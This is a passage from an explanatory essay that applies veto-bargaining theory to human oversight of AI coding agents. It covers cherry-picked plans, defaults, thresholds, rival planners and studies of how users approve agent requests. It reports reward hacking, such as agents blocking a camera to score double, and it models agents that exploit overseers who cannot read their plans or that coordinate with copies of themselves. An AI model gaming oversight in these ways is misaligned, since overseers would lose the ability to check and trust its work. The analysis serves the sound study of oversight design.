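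The last setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Agents with long planning horizons learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, but MONA's agent did not.

These results depend on how the overseer forms her judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden signals came back, and the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. Many developers reward individual steps in a similar way. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that earlier work on agents typically scores a step by running the task onward from it several times and looking at the results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes feedback on individual steps as a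 central technical problem in training them. Feedback that rewards whatever worked gives little protection against a planner that lowers the default.

An overseer also has to judge a huge number of steps, so developers would probably train a model to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid with the camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained using MONA with exact approval never hacked and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced exact approval with simple trained classifiers, the best agent still never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. The result shows that poor approval can make an agent useless, but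 it doesn't show whether a well-trained agent would avoid reward hacking under the same approval.

Even with good approval, MONA has a drawback. It keeps an agent from learning harmful strategies that people don't understand, but also brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder, and that an overseer would have marked down, but that turned out to be excellent. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought were too weak to do serious harm in this way, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, which could include an agent with access to a company's only copy of its data.

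## Veto holders that cannot judge the plan

The setter model assumes that the veto holder knows what a plan is worth to her, but the shop's owner may not. A migration file can contain hundreds of commands, and if she can't follow them, she knows only that the agent chose this file over the others it could have submitted.

That alone should make her wary, because the agent has its own reasons for picking. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali and colleagues work out how far this suspicion can go. One of their examples is the Treaty of Versailles, which the US Senate rejected in 1919. Article X committed member countries to come to one another's aid, and critics suspected its real purpose was to move power from Congress to the president.

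### Eight possible plans

Suppose the agent knows of eight migrations that would work. Each is worth x to the agent and 2 − x to the owner, and stopping is worth 0 to both. The values of x are drawn independently from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small values are more common than large ones. The agent sees all eight and submits one. The owner can tell what the submitted migration is worth only a quarter of the time, and the agent doesn't know in advance whether the owner will be able to.

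About 86% of such migrations have an x below 2 and so benefit both sides. The average one is worth 1 to the owner, so she would approve a migration drawn at random. But the agent would rather submit one with a high x.

Suppose the agent's favourite migration has an x of 3.5, and the best one that also benefits her has an x of 1.8. If she can read the one it submits, she will reject the favourite but approve the other. If she approved everything she couldn't read, the favourite would pass three times in four and bring the agent 2.6 on average, so the agent would submit it. Across all possible sets of eight migrations, the agent would submit ones that harm her often enough that she would lose by approving what she couldn't read. But if she refused everything she couldn't read, the favourite would never pass, so the agent would always submit a migration that helps her when it had one, and she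 would do better to approve the migrations she couldn't read.

Neither rule is stable, so in equilibrium she approves about 17% of unreadable plans. The agent then cherry-picks only if its favourite plan is worth at least about three times as much to it as the best plan that helps both. It submits a plan that benefits both sides in 84% of cases, but only 34% of its plans pass. Of those 34 percentage points, 21 come from good plans that she can read and 13 from plans she approves without being able to read them.

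Her distrust is justified. When the agent submits a plan that helps her, it chooses the one with the highest x, which leaves her very little. She can lose a lot when it cherry-picks, so a 16% chance of that is enough to cancel her gains from the other plans.

| How the plan is chosen | Agent's average payoff | Owner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The agent binds itself to submit a plan that helps both, if it has one | 1.47 | 0.53 |
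| Someone draws one of the eight at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The agent would gain about 55% by giving up its choice altogether, because the owner would then approve any plan she couldn't read. The random draw works in the model because chance, not the agent, determines the eight plans. But a coding agent that wrote all eight files itself could make them all bad for her.

The problem gets worse as the number of plans grows. The agent then almost always submits one that benefits both sides, but the approval rate in this example falls towards 25%, so the owner approves little beyond what she can read. Ali and colleagues also consider a proposer who finds plans one at a time and decides when to stop looking. In one case, doubling the search speed lowers the proposer's payoff by 44% and the responder's by 35%. A faster searcher can hold out for a plan that suits it better, and the responder trusts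 it less. Developers who make a coding agent more capable may therefore get less of its work approved, unless the owner also gets better at checking it.

By the model's formulas, raising her chance of reading the plan from 25% to 50% would double both payoffs and lift the approval rate to about 68%. The agent would submit the same plans, but more of them would pass. Once her chance reaches about two thirds, she approves everything she can't read, and any further increase raises her payoff and lowers the agent's.

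### When a bad default produces blind approval

In the example, stopping is worth 0 to the owner. A worse default changes her behaviour, most clearly if she can never read a plan. The agent then has no reason to moderate and always submits its favourite. The largest of eight draws averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 = 2.72,

so she can expect 2 − 2.72, or about −0.72, from approving. She refuses every time, although the agent nearly always has a plan that would have helped them both.

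Now suppose a refusal would leave her with a half-converted database, so that r = −1. She still expects to lose 0.72 by approving, but she would lose more by refusing, so she approves whatever the agent submits. She trusts the agent no more than before, though someone who saw only her approvals would think she trusted it completely.

By the same calculation, if the agent picks from n plans, she approves a plan she cannot judge as long as 2 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) is at least r. She therefore stops approving once the agent has too many plans to choose from.

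| Reversion value (r) | Most plans the agent can choose from before she refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 10 |
| −2 | 30 |
| −3 | 82 |

Each unit taken off the default lets the agent choose from roughly three times as many plans and still get her approval.

An owner who can't read the plans may approve one that gives her less than r, because r sets a minimum only for her average payoff. If she could read them, she would reject any such plan. With eight plans and r = −1, the agent's favourite gives her less than −1 about a third of the time.

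If she can read a quarter of the plans, as in the original example, the agent moderates its plans a little. She then approves 17% of the plans she can't read when r is 0, and all of them when r falls to about −0.7, which is a fairly small change in the default.

Restoring the default to 0 would save an owner who can't read any plans from the average loss of 0.72, but she would go back to refusing every plan and so wouldn't get a checkout page.

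### Evidence that the planner designs

A planner often also supplies the evidence about its plan. Kim and colleagues add this to the setter model by letting the proposer design a test and requiring it to report the result truthfully.

Suppose the town library wants a 10% budget rise, and the budget stays the same if the council refuses. Nobody knows which change would suit the council best, and every figure from a 10% cut to a 10% rise is equally likely. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, so the council accepts a rise of up to twice the figure it expects to be best. Without evidence, it expects the best figure to be 0, so it refuses any rise.

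The library could commission a thorough study that gave the council the exact figure. If the library had to name its request beforehand, it would do best to ask for 6.7%. The council would approve if its best figure turned out to be at least 3.3%, which would happen a third of the time.

The library does better with a less detailed study that reports only whether the best figure is above or below a 3.3% budget cut. Two times in three, the study reports "above". The council then expects the best figure to be a 3.3% increase and accepts a 6.7% increase. The same request now passes twice as often, but a fully informed council would have refused it in half of those cases. On average, the council is no better off than if it had frozen the budget.

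Kim and colleagues prove that a proposer who dislikes risk can't do better than a well-chosen yes-or-no test or, in some cases, offering no evidence. The default determines which is better for the library. If a refusal meant a 5% cut instead of a freeze, the council would accept a 5% rise without any evidence, and by the same method the library would do best to provide none. So a worse default can also leave the veto holder knowing less, because the planner no longer needs to persuade her.

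All this holds only if the library must run the study it announced and report what it finds. If it learned the answer privately and could claim anything, the council would ignore its claims, since the library wants a rise whatever the right figure is. A coding agent is close to the model if it chooses which tests to run on its migration and a separate program reports the results. A summary the agent writes itself deserves less trust.

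### How often people approve agents' requests

People who supervise coding agents often can't judge what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking permission to run "python3 setup.py". The script can contain any code, even though the prompt looks routine. Of the 290 reports in that paper, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

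Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence, because it knew which commands should be rejected.

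The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may look more closely at plans, which are easier to understand than single commands. But a developer can also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and she loses little if Claude then writes a new one. The 39% rejection rate may therefore reflect developers' preferences and the convenience of getting a new plan by default more than concerns about safety.

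Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share is 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so developers who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with actions. But developers are more careful with some actions than others, and only 21% often approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and connected tools.

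Approving an action that goes beyond the task is not always an error either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven overreached, for example by reading bank activity to help with a trip's budget. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of the overreach while the agent was working. Some may not have noticed the overreach, but others may have been glad of the help. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn designers against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may come from fatigue.

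Approval also rises with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, but they did not directly measure the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates that year.

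In the cherry-picking model, a reviewer who reads fewer plans should also approve fewer of those she hasn't read. These reviewers seem to have read fewer plans and approved more of the unread ones. That is reasonable if the agents' mistakes are honest and becoming less frequent, but it would be dangerous with an agent that picks its submissions to suit itself.

### What reviewing costs

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers say that agents have reduced their workload, but 63% rate at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who complained that checking most of the agent's actions took several times longer than doing the work alone.

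Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The users generally expected the kinds they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. The cherry-picking model assumes the owner is equally likely to understand a good plan and a bad one. If harmful plans are harder to read, the agent risks less by submitting them. But these were ratings of written scenarios, and people who had experienced a failure themselves rated it as less serious and usually as easier to notice.

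In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how better information affects reviewers' judgments and how long it takes to read. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

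| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

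More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also found both fuller displays much more tiring than the short description.

Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous requests are. If one request in twenty is dangerous and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment, moving from the first display to the last adds about 18 minutes of reading and three or four wrong refusals of harmless requests for each additional dangerous action stopped. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, it adds about 15 hours of reading and about 190 wrong refusals for each. A developer who skims routine prompts may therefore be choosing sensibly, unless the rare dangerous command could destroy something she can't replace.

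## Choosing the default and strengthening the veto holder

An owner who can't judge a plan may still be able to choose what happens when she refuses it. Usually she should choose the outcome that is best for her, and Oregon's safety net, a good trusted model and an easy rollback all help by raising r. But if the planner knows something she doesn't, her best default can be one she would dislike in most cases.

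### A default that is usually too high

Mylovanov proves that, under certain conditions, a veto holder who chooses the default well can do as well with only a veto as under any other arrangement without payments. The veto holder then doesn't need the right to edit proposals or a list of permitted ones.

Suppose each of the shop's jobs needs a computing budget between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars, with every figure equally likely. Only the agent can observe a job's need, and its preferred budget is always 0.1 higher. Mylovanov calls this excess the agent's bias, b. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the budget and the need. If the agent sets the budgets alone, each is 0.1 too high and the owner loses 0.01 per job. If she ignores the agent and gives every job 0.5, she loses 0.083 per job on average.

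Now suppose the owner can veto a request, and any job whose request she vetoes gets 0.9 automatically. When a job needs less than 0.8, the agent asks for what it wants. The owner can tell that the request is 0.1 too high, but she approves it because the 0.9 that follows a veto would be even further from what the job needs. When a job needs more than 0.8, the agent wants more than 0.9 but asks for 0.9, because she vetoes anything higher. Her veto makes sense if she believes that a higher request would come from a job that needs about 0.9.

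On four jobs in five, she still loses 0.01. On the rest, the budget of 0.9 is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but never by more than 0.1, and her average loss is 0.0033. Her expected loss is therefore

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 ≈ 0.0087.

This is only 13% less than if the agent decided alone, but no fixed set of permitted budgets would do better.

*Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) gives formulas for other defaults. The table uses them for the equilibrium in which the agent's requests reveal the most.

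| Budget after a veto | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0113 |
| 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 1 | 0.0093 |
| No veto (the agent decides) | 0.0100 |

A default of 0.5 gives the owner a reason to interfere, even though it looks sensible because it is the average need. If the agent honestly asked for 0.6, she would know the job needed 0.5 and would veto the request to get exactly that. The agent foresees this and makes its requests vaguer. For jobs that need between 0.4 and 0.8, it asks only for 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so she learns less about what they need.

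A default above 0.9 causes a different problem, because the agent can get that budget by provoking a veto. The best default is therefore the highest budget she wants to allow, which in this example is 1 − b. It becomes more extreme as the agent's bias shrinks, so with a bias of 0.01 it would be 0.99.

In the setter model, a default far from the veto holder's ideal gives the planner leverage, but it doesn't here because the planner also finds 0.9 too high for most jobs. A planner that always wanted the largest budget would provoke a veto every time to get 0.9, so this default suits only a planner whose preferred budgets are close to the owner's.

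Mylovanov's general result also requires that the agent's bias not switch from wanting too much on small jobs to wanting too little on large ones. If it does, the owner can't achieve some outcomes, though she may still be able to achieve the best one. The owner must know the bias and be able to commit to the default, because after vetoing a small job's request she would rather give it less than 0.9. She must also be able to deliver the default without the planner, which is easy for a computing budget but hard for a finished migration.

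Even then, the two sides might settle into a worse pattern of requests and vetoes. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that, with a default of 0.9, no other equilibrium is better for either side than the good one. This is a reason to expect the good equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee it.

### Is a veto better than letting the planner decide?

The table also shows that an owner stuck with a default of 0 or 0.5 would do better to give up her veto. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) likewise finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. By Dessein's condition, as Mylovanov restates it, letting the agent decide is better when the bias b is at most a third of the distance from the default to 1. With a bias of 0.1, the condition holds for defaults up to 0.7.

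Marino (2007) disagreed in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. In Marino's model, a veto is better than delegation, however far apart the two sides are, if it makes the agent drop poor projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the difference between Marino's and Dessein's results to how often each kind of case comes up. Some economists thought the results differed because Marino assumed a low default and Dessein a high one. With a default of 0.5, a job that needs between 0.4 and 0.5 gets 0.5. The owner's average loss on such jobs is 0.0033, compared with 0.01 if the agent decides. When every need is equally likely, only a tenth of the jobs fall in this range. If more than a quarter did, and the others were spread evenly, the veto would be better overall.

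A veto is worth having when the default is about right for a large share of cases. If the default is to stop, those cases are proposals that should never run, such as a migration that would wipe the shop's database. Marino's analysis fits a checker that guards against such proposals, while Dessein's fits one that mostly adjusts the size of reasonable requests.

Dessein's comparison also depends on the choice of equilibrium. Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that Dessein used the most informative equilibrium, but they describe a less informative one in which the owner does equally well with or without the veto.

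### A threshold above the reversion value

In the running example, where the job is worth 10 and the planner takes x, the owner can also strengthen her veto by demanding more than r. If she commits to refusing any plan that leaves her with less than 7, the planner can take at most 3, whether r is 0 or 3.

The drawback is that the job doesn't get done if the planner can't comply. Suppose the planner needs at least 1, 3 or 5 for computing time to do the job. The three amounts are equally likely, and only the planner knows which applies. A selfish planner takes as much as the threshold allows.

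| Acceptance threshold | Chance that the job gets done | What she gets on average if r = 0 | What she gets on average if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 67% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 33% | 3 | 5 |

All three thresholds are better for her than accepting anything worth at least r. With r = 0, she should choose the lowest. With r = 3, a threshold of 7 is best because she loses less by refusing. A better default therefore also lets her set a higher threshold.

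When the veto holder can read only some plans, Ali and colleagues find that she can gain by committing in advance to refuse unreadable ones more often than she otherwise would, because the planner then has less to gain from submitting one that harms her. But the planner will still risk submitting unreadable plans unless a readable one gives it enough. The best plan for her to aim for can therefore be one the planner prefers to her favourite.

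### Can software commit where people cannot?

A threshold works only if the planner expects the veto holder to enforce it. A person is tempted to abandon her threshold whenever refusing would leave her worse off, but a program that compares two numbers is not, and it can even follow rules that look absurd in a particular case.

Hu and Lei (2024), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, give an example about a policy maker and an adviser that also fits the shop. A fault is equally likely to need a small patch or a full rewrite, and only the agent knows which. The owner gains 1 from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. The agent gets 1 from a patch, 2 from a rewrite and nothing from a refusal, whichever repair is right.

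If the owner approved everything, the agent would always propose a rewrite, and she would lose 1 on average. Suppose instead that her checker approves every patch and a random half of the rewrites. Both proposals are then worth 1 to the agent, so it gains nothing by proposing the wrong one. A slightly lower approval rate for rewrites would make it prefer a patch, even when a rewrite is needed. The owner gets 0.75 on average, but half of the rewrites she needs don't happen. A program can follow this rule with just a random number generator, but a person would struggle to, because once the agent proposes rewrites only when they are right, every refusal is a loss to the owner.

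The weak point is that people can change the program. If the shop needs its page by Friday, the agent can keep submitting plans that take 9 and wait for the owner to lower the threshold. Developers do relax their rules when refusals cause too many problems. Anthropic did so when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, though it was trying to help harmless users, not giving in to a planner that had held out. The owner could require a month's notice for any change to the threshold, but then she would also have to wait a month to fix a badly chosen one.

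Mylovanov's approach needs less commitment, because the owner binds herself only to the default and can still approve whatever she likes. A default can also be built into the system, for example by leaving the old checkout page running. The owner also doesn't need to foresee every kind of plan. Justice Byron White made a similar point in 1983, dissenting when the American Supreme Court struck down a veto that Congress had kept over decisions it delegated. Without the veto, White wrote, Congress would face the "hopeless task" of writing laws for endless special circumstances, or would have to give up its lawmaking role.

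If one program can commit, others can too. For example, either subagent in Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown design could commit to vetoing any proposal that gave it less than 6 out of 10. If both did, nothing would pass. A subagent that expects the other to give in has a reason to commit first, which could make such clashes more likely. The designers could make one subagent's veto work only half the time, but then half of the harmful actions that only this subagent would stop would go ahead.

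A planner that deals with the same veto holder repeatedly might also punish her for using her veto. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* studies this with two members who take turns to propose. A demand of size x gives the proposer x and costs the other member x, and blocking it costs the other member c. Suppose that after any veto, the two would pass only empty proposals forever. To avoid this, the responding member accepts demands of up to

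c(1 + δ),

where δ is how much the next round counts compared with the present one. If c is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the limit is 0.9. Without the threat it would be 0.5.

But the threat fails if proposers may ask for any amount, because after a veto the next proposer would do better to ask for 0.5, which the other member would accept, than to keep making empty proposals. The threat still works if the rules allow only the original demand or an empty proposal. Designers who worry that a planner will punish its checker therefore have a reason to let the planner reduce its requests.

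The same paper describes training pairs of simple learning programs to play a related game. In one setting, the programs agreed in 95% of the final rounds, but only 0.3% of the pairs had learned rules that neither program could gain by breaking at any point, including during a dispute. With different starting values, they agreed in 77% of rounds, and about 38% of the pairs had learned such rules. Many months of smooth approvals therefore wouldn't show that the threats of a checker or its planner would hold up in a dispute.

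### Veto threats and menus

A planner that is unsure what the veto holder wants may give up some of its power voluntarily. Suppose the town library wants a 10% budget rise, a veto freezes the budget, and the council's ideal rise is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 10%. The library's loss grows with the square of the distance from 10%. If the library can make only one offer, its best offer is 6.7%. A council whose ideal rise is less than half of that will veto it.

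The council could first say whether it is likely to object, as in Matthews's model of veto threats, where the threat isn't binding. A council that wants more than about 7.9% says that it won't object, and the library asks for the full 10%. Any other council threatens a veto, and the library asks for 5.9%. The threat is believable because a council that wants a large rise would rather have 10% than 5.9%. But a council that wants less than 2.9% still vetoes the 5.9% request.

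The library does even better by offering a menu of every rise up to 10% and letting the council choose.

| Procedure | Chance of a veto | Average rise | Council's average distance from its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer of 6.7% | 33% | 4.4% | 1.7 points |
| Veto threat first, then one offer | 29% | 5.0% | 1.3 points |
| Menu of every rise up to 10% | 0% | 5.0% | 0 |

With the menu, the council always gets its favourite, as though it had written the budget itself. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden explain in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* why the library would offer so much. If the library removed every option between 4% and 6%, a council that wanted 4.5% would choose 4%, and one that wanted 5.5% would choose 6%. If councils that want small rises are at least as common as those that want large ones, the library would lose at least as much as it gained on average from removing these options.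 Keeping them also protects it from the extremes.

If large ideals are more common and the library cares equally about each percentage point, the library offers only 10%. The menu tends to shrink as the council becomes more likely to agree with the library, because the library worries less about a veto. A checker therefore can't count on a planner to offer a good menu, especially if the checker is known to be easy to please.

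Designers could require the planner to submit several options. Many countries choose judges this way, with one body nominating several candidates and another appointing from among them, and managers in the American government long had to choose new staff from three candidates. But Ali and colleagues show that a short list can backfire when the veto holder can't always judge the options on it.

In their example of eight possible migrations, where the owner can read a quarter of the plans, she and the agent agree 34% of the time when the agent submits one plan. If it must submit two and she can read either both or neither, they agree only about 25% of the time. With one plan, the agent had to choose between a moderate one, which she would approve if she could read it, and a greedy one, but with two it can submit one of each. If she can't read them, choosing blindly is too risky, so she refuses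 both. She still does slightly better than before, because she picks the moderate plan when she can read them, but the agent does worse.

A long enough menu restores the veto holder's trust, because the agent runs out of greedy plans to put on it. When the number of possible plans is large, the menu must contain at least 37% of them before the veto holder will choose one blindly. That could work for a shortlist of job candidates, but it would be of little use with a coding agent, which can write enough greedy variants to fill the menu.

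### Rival planners

The planner's bargaining power comes from being the only one who proposes. Suppose two equally good planners submit plans for the same job at the same time, and the owner takes the better plan. Each planner can win by asking for slightly less than the other, so their demands fall until they cover only what the planners need to do the job. If one planner's work is worth 10 to the owner and the other's is worth 6, the better planner can still take 4, the same amount it could take if the substitute were a trusted model whose work is worth 6.

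Rivals can also coordinate. If r = 0 and both ask for 10, the owner has no reason to prefer either, and each wins half the jobs and gets 5 on average. One that asks for slightly less gets almost 10 once, but if the other then starts to compete, both get nothing from later jobs. Coordinating pays when

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10,

which means that the next job must count at least half as much as the present one. With ten planners, it must count at least 90% as much. More rivals therefore make coordination harder, but agents that handle hundreds of jobs a day would put nearly full weight on the next one.

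Planners from different companies would probably find it harder to coordinate than copies of one model, which may not need to exchange messages because each can expect the others to reason as it does. If rival planners do coordinate, the owner is back to r, so the owner still needs a good default. Rivals also cost more to run, and the owner must be able to compare their plans, or the job will go to the planner whose plan merely looks best.

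### A right to amend

A veto holder who could rewrite proposals would be in the strongest position, provided she understood the plan. In the running example, she could strike out whatever the planner takes for itself and keep the full 10. But a checker able to do this well could have written the plan herself.

A right to amend can leave both the veto holder and the planner worse off if she relies on the planner for information. Suppose the owner in the computing example can set any budget after hearing the agent's request. If the agent reveals what a job needs, she will cut the extra 0.1, so it stops revealing this. In the standard theory of such conversations, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the job needs more or less than 0.3. She then grants 0.65 or 0.15. Her expected loss is 0.031, more than three times her loss if the agent decides, and the agent is much worse off too.

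Even a small extra power can hurt the owner. Suppose she has the best default, 0.9, but may also impose a budget of 0.5. She will impose it when the agent requests between 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent will stop making those requests honestly. Mylovanov proves that she can reach her best outcome only if, of the budgets she would otherwise approve, a refusal lets her impose the highest and no other.

### The case for leaving the planner some power

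All these remedies take power away from the planner, and if they go too far, one cost is that less gets decided. At Antarctic Treaty meetings, any government with a vote can block a proposal. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* found that 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement led to an adopted text at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38% of proposals for something new. These figures exaggerate the difference, because many revisions are routine and most new proposals pass within two meetings. But some proposals take much longer. In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin, and the governments were still discussing it in 2026.

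The other drawback is that a planner with nothing to gain may not look for good plans. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel made this argument about US congressional committees in 1987. Some bills reach the full House under a closed rule, which forbids amendments. If members could rewrite every bill to suit themselves, a committee would gain little from studying its subject. The closed rule lets the committee keep some of the benefit of its expertise, and in return the House gets better-informed bills. Later researchers disagreed about how much information a closed rule brings out, partly because they assumed different equilibria. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that a closed rule, at its most informative, brings out more information than free amendment does.

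Suppose a planner can find a plan worth 10 with probability q, but searching costs it 5q². If it may keep s of the plan's value, it chooses q = s/10. With a refusal worth 0, the owner gets

(10 − s) × s/10

on average. She gets nothing if the planner may keep nothing, because it then doesn't search. She also gets nothing if it keeps all 10. A threshold of 7 gives her 2.1, and a threshold of 5 gives her 2.5, which is the most she can get.

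This argument applies less directly to software. A coding agent doesn't need a share of the job's value to work hard, because its developers choose what to reward. If they rewarded it for the value it leaves the owner, she could be as strict as she liked. But if training rewards only approval, an agent facing a very strict checker may learn to submit small, safe plans and stop looking for better ones.

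A veto holder who can judge plans better can encourage the planner to search more. In Ali and colleagues' model, the proposer searches harder as the veto holder learns to read more of its plans, because more of its good ones then pass. In the example of eight migrations, the proposer's effort rises until the veto holder can read about two thirds of them, and then falls.

An owner with several agents and too little time to supervise them all may therefore do best to concentrate on a few. Below the two-thirds point, doubling the share of an agent's plans that she can read makes the agent search twice as hard and doubles her gain from each successful search. If search costs grow with the square of effort, as in the example above, her total gain from that agent quadruples, whereas splitting the same attention between two agents would only double her total gain.
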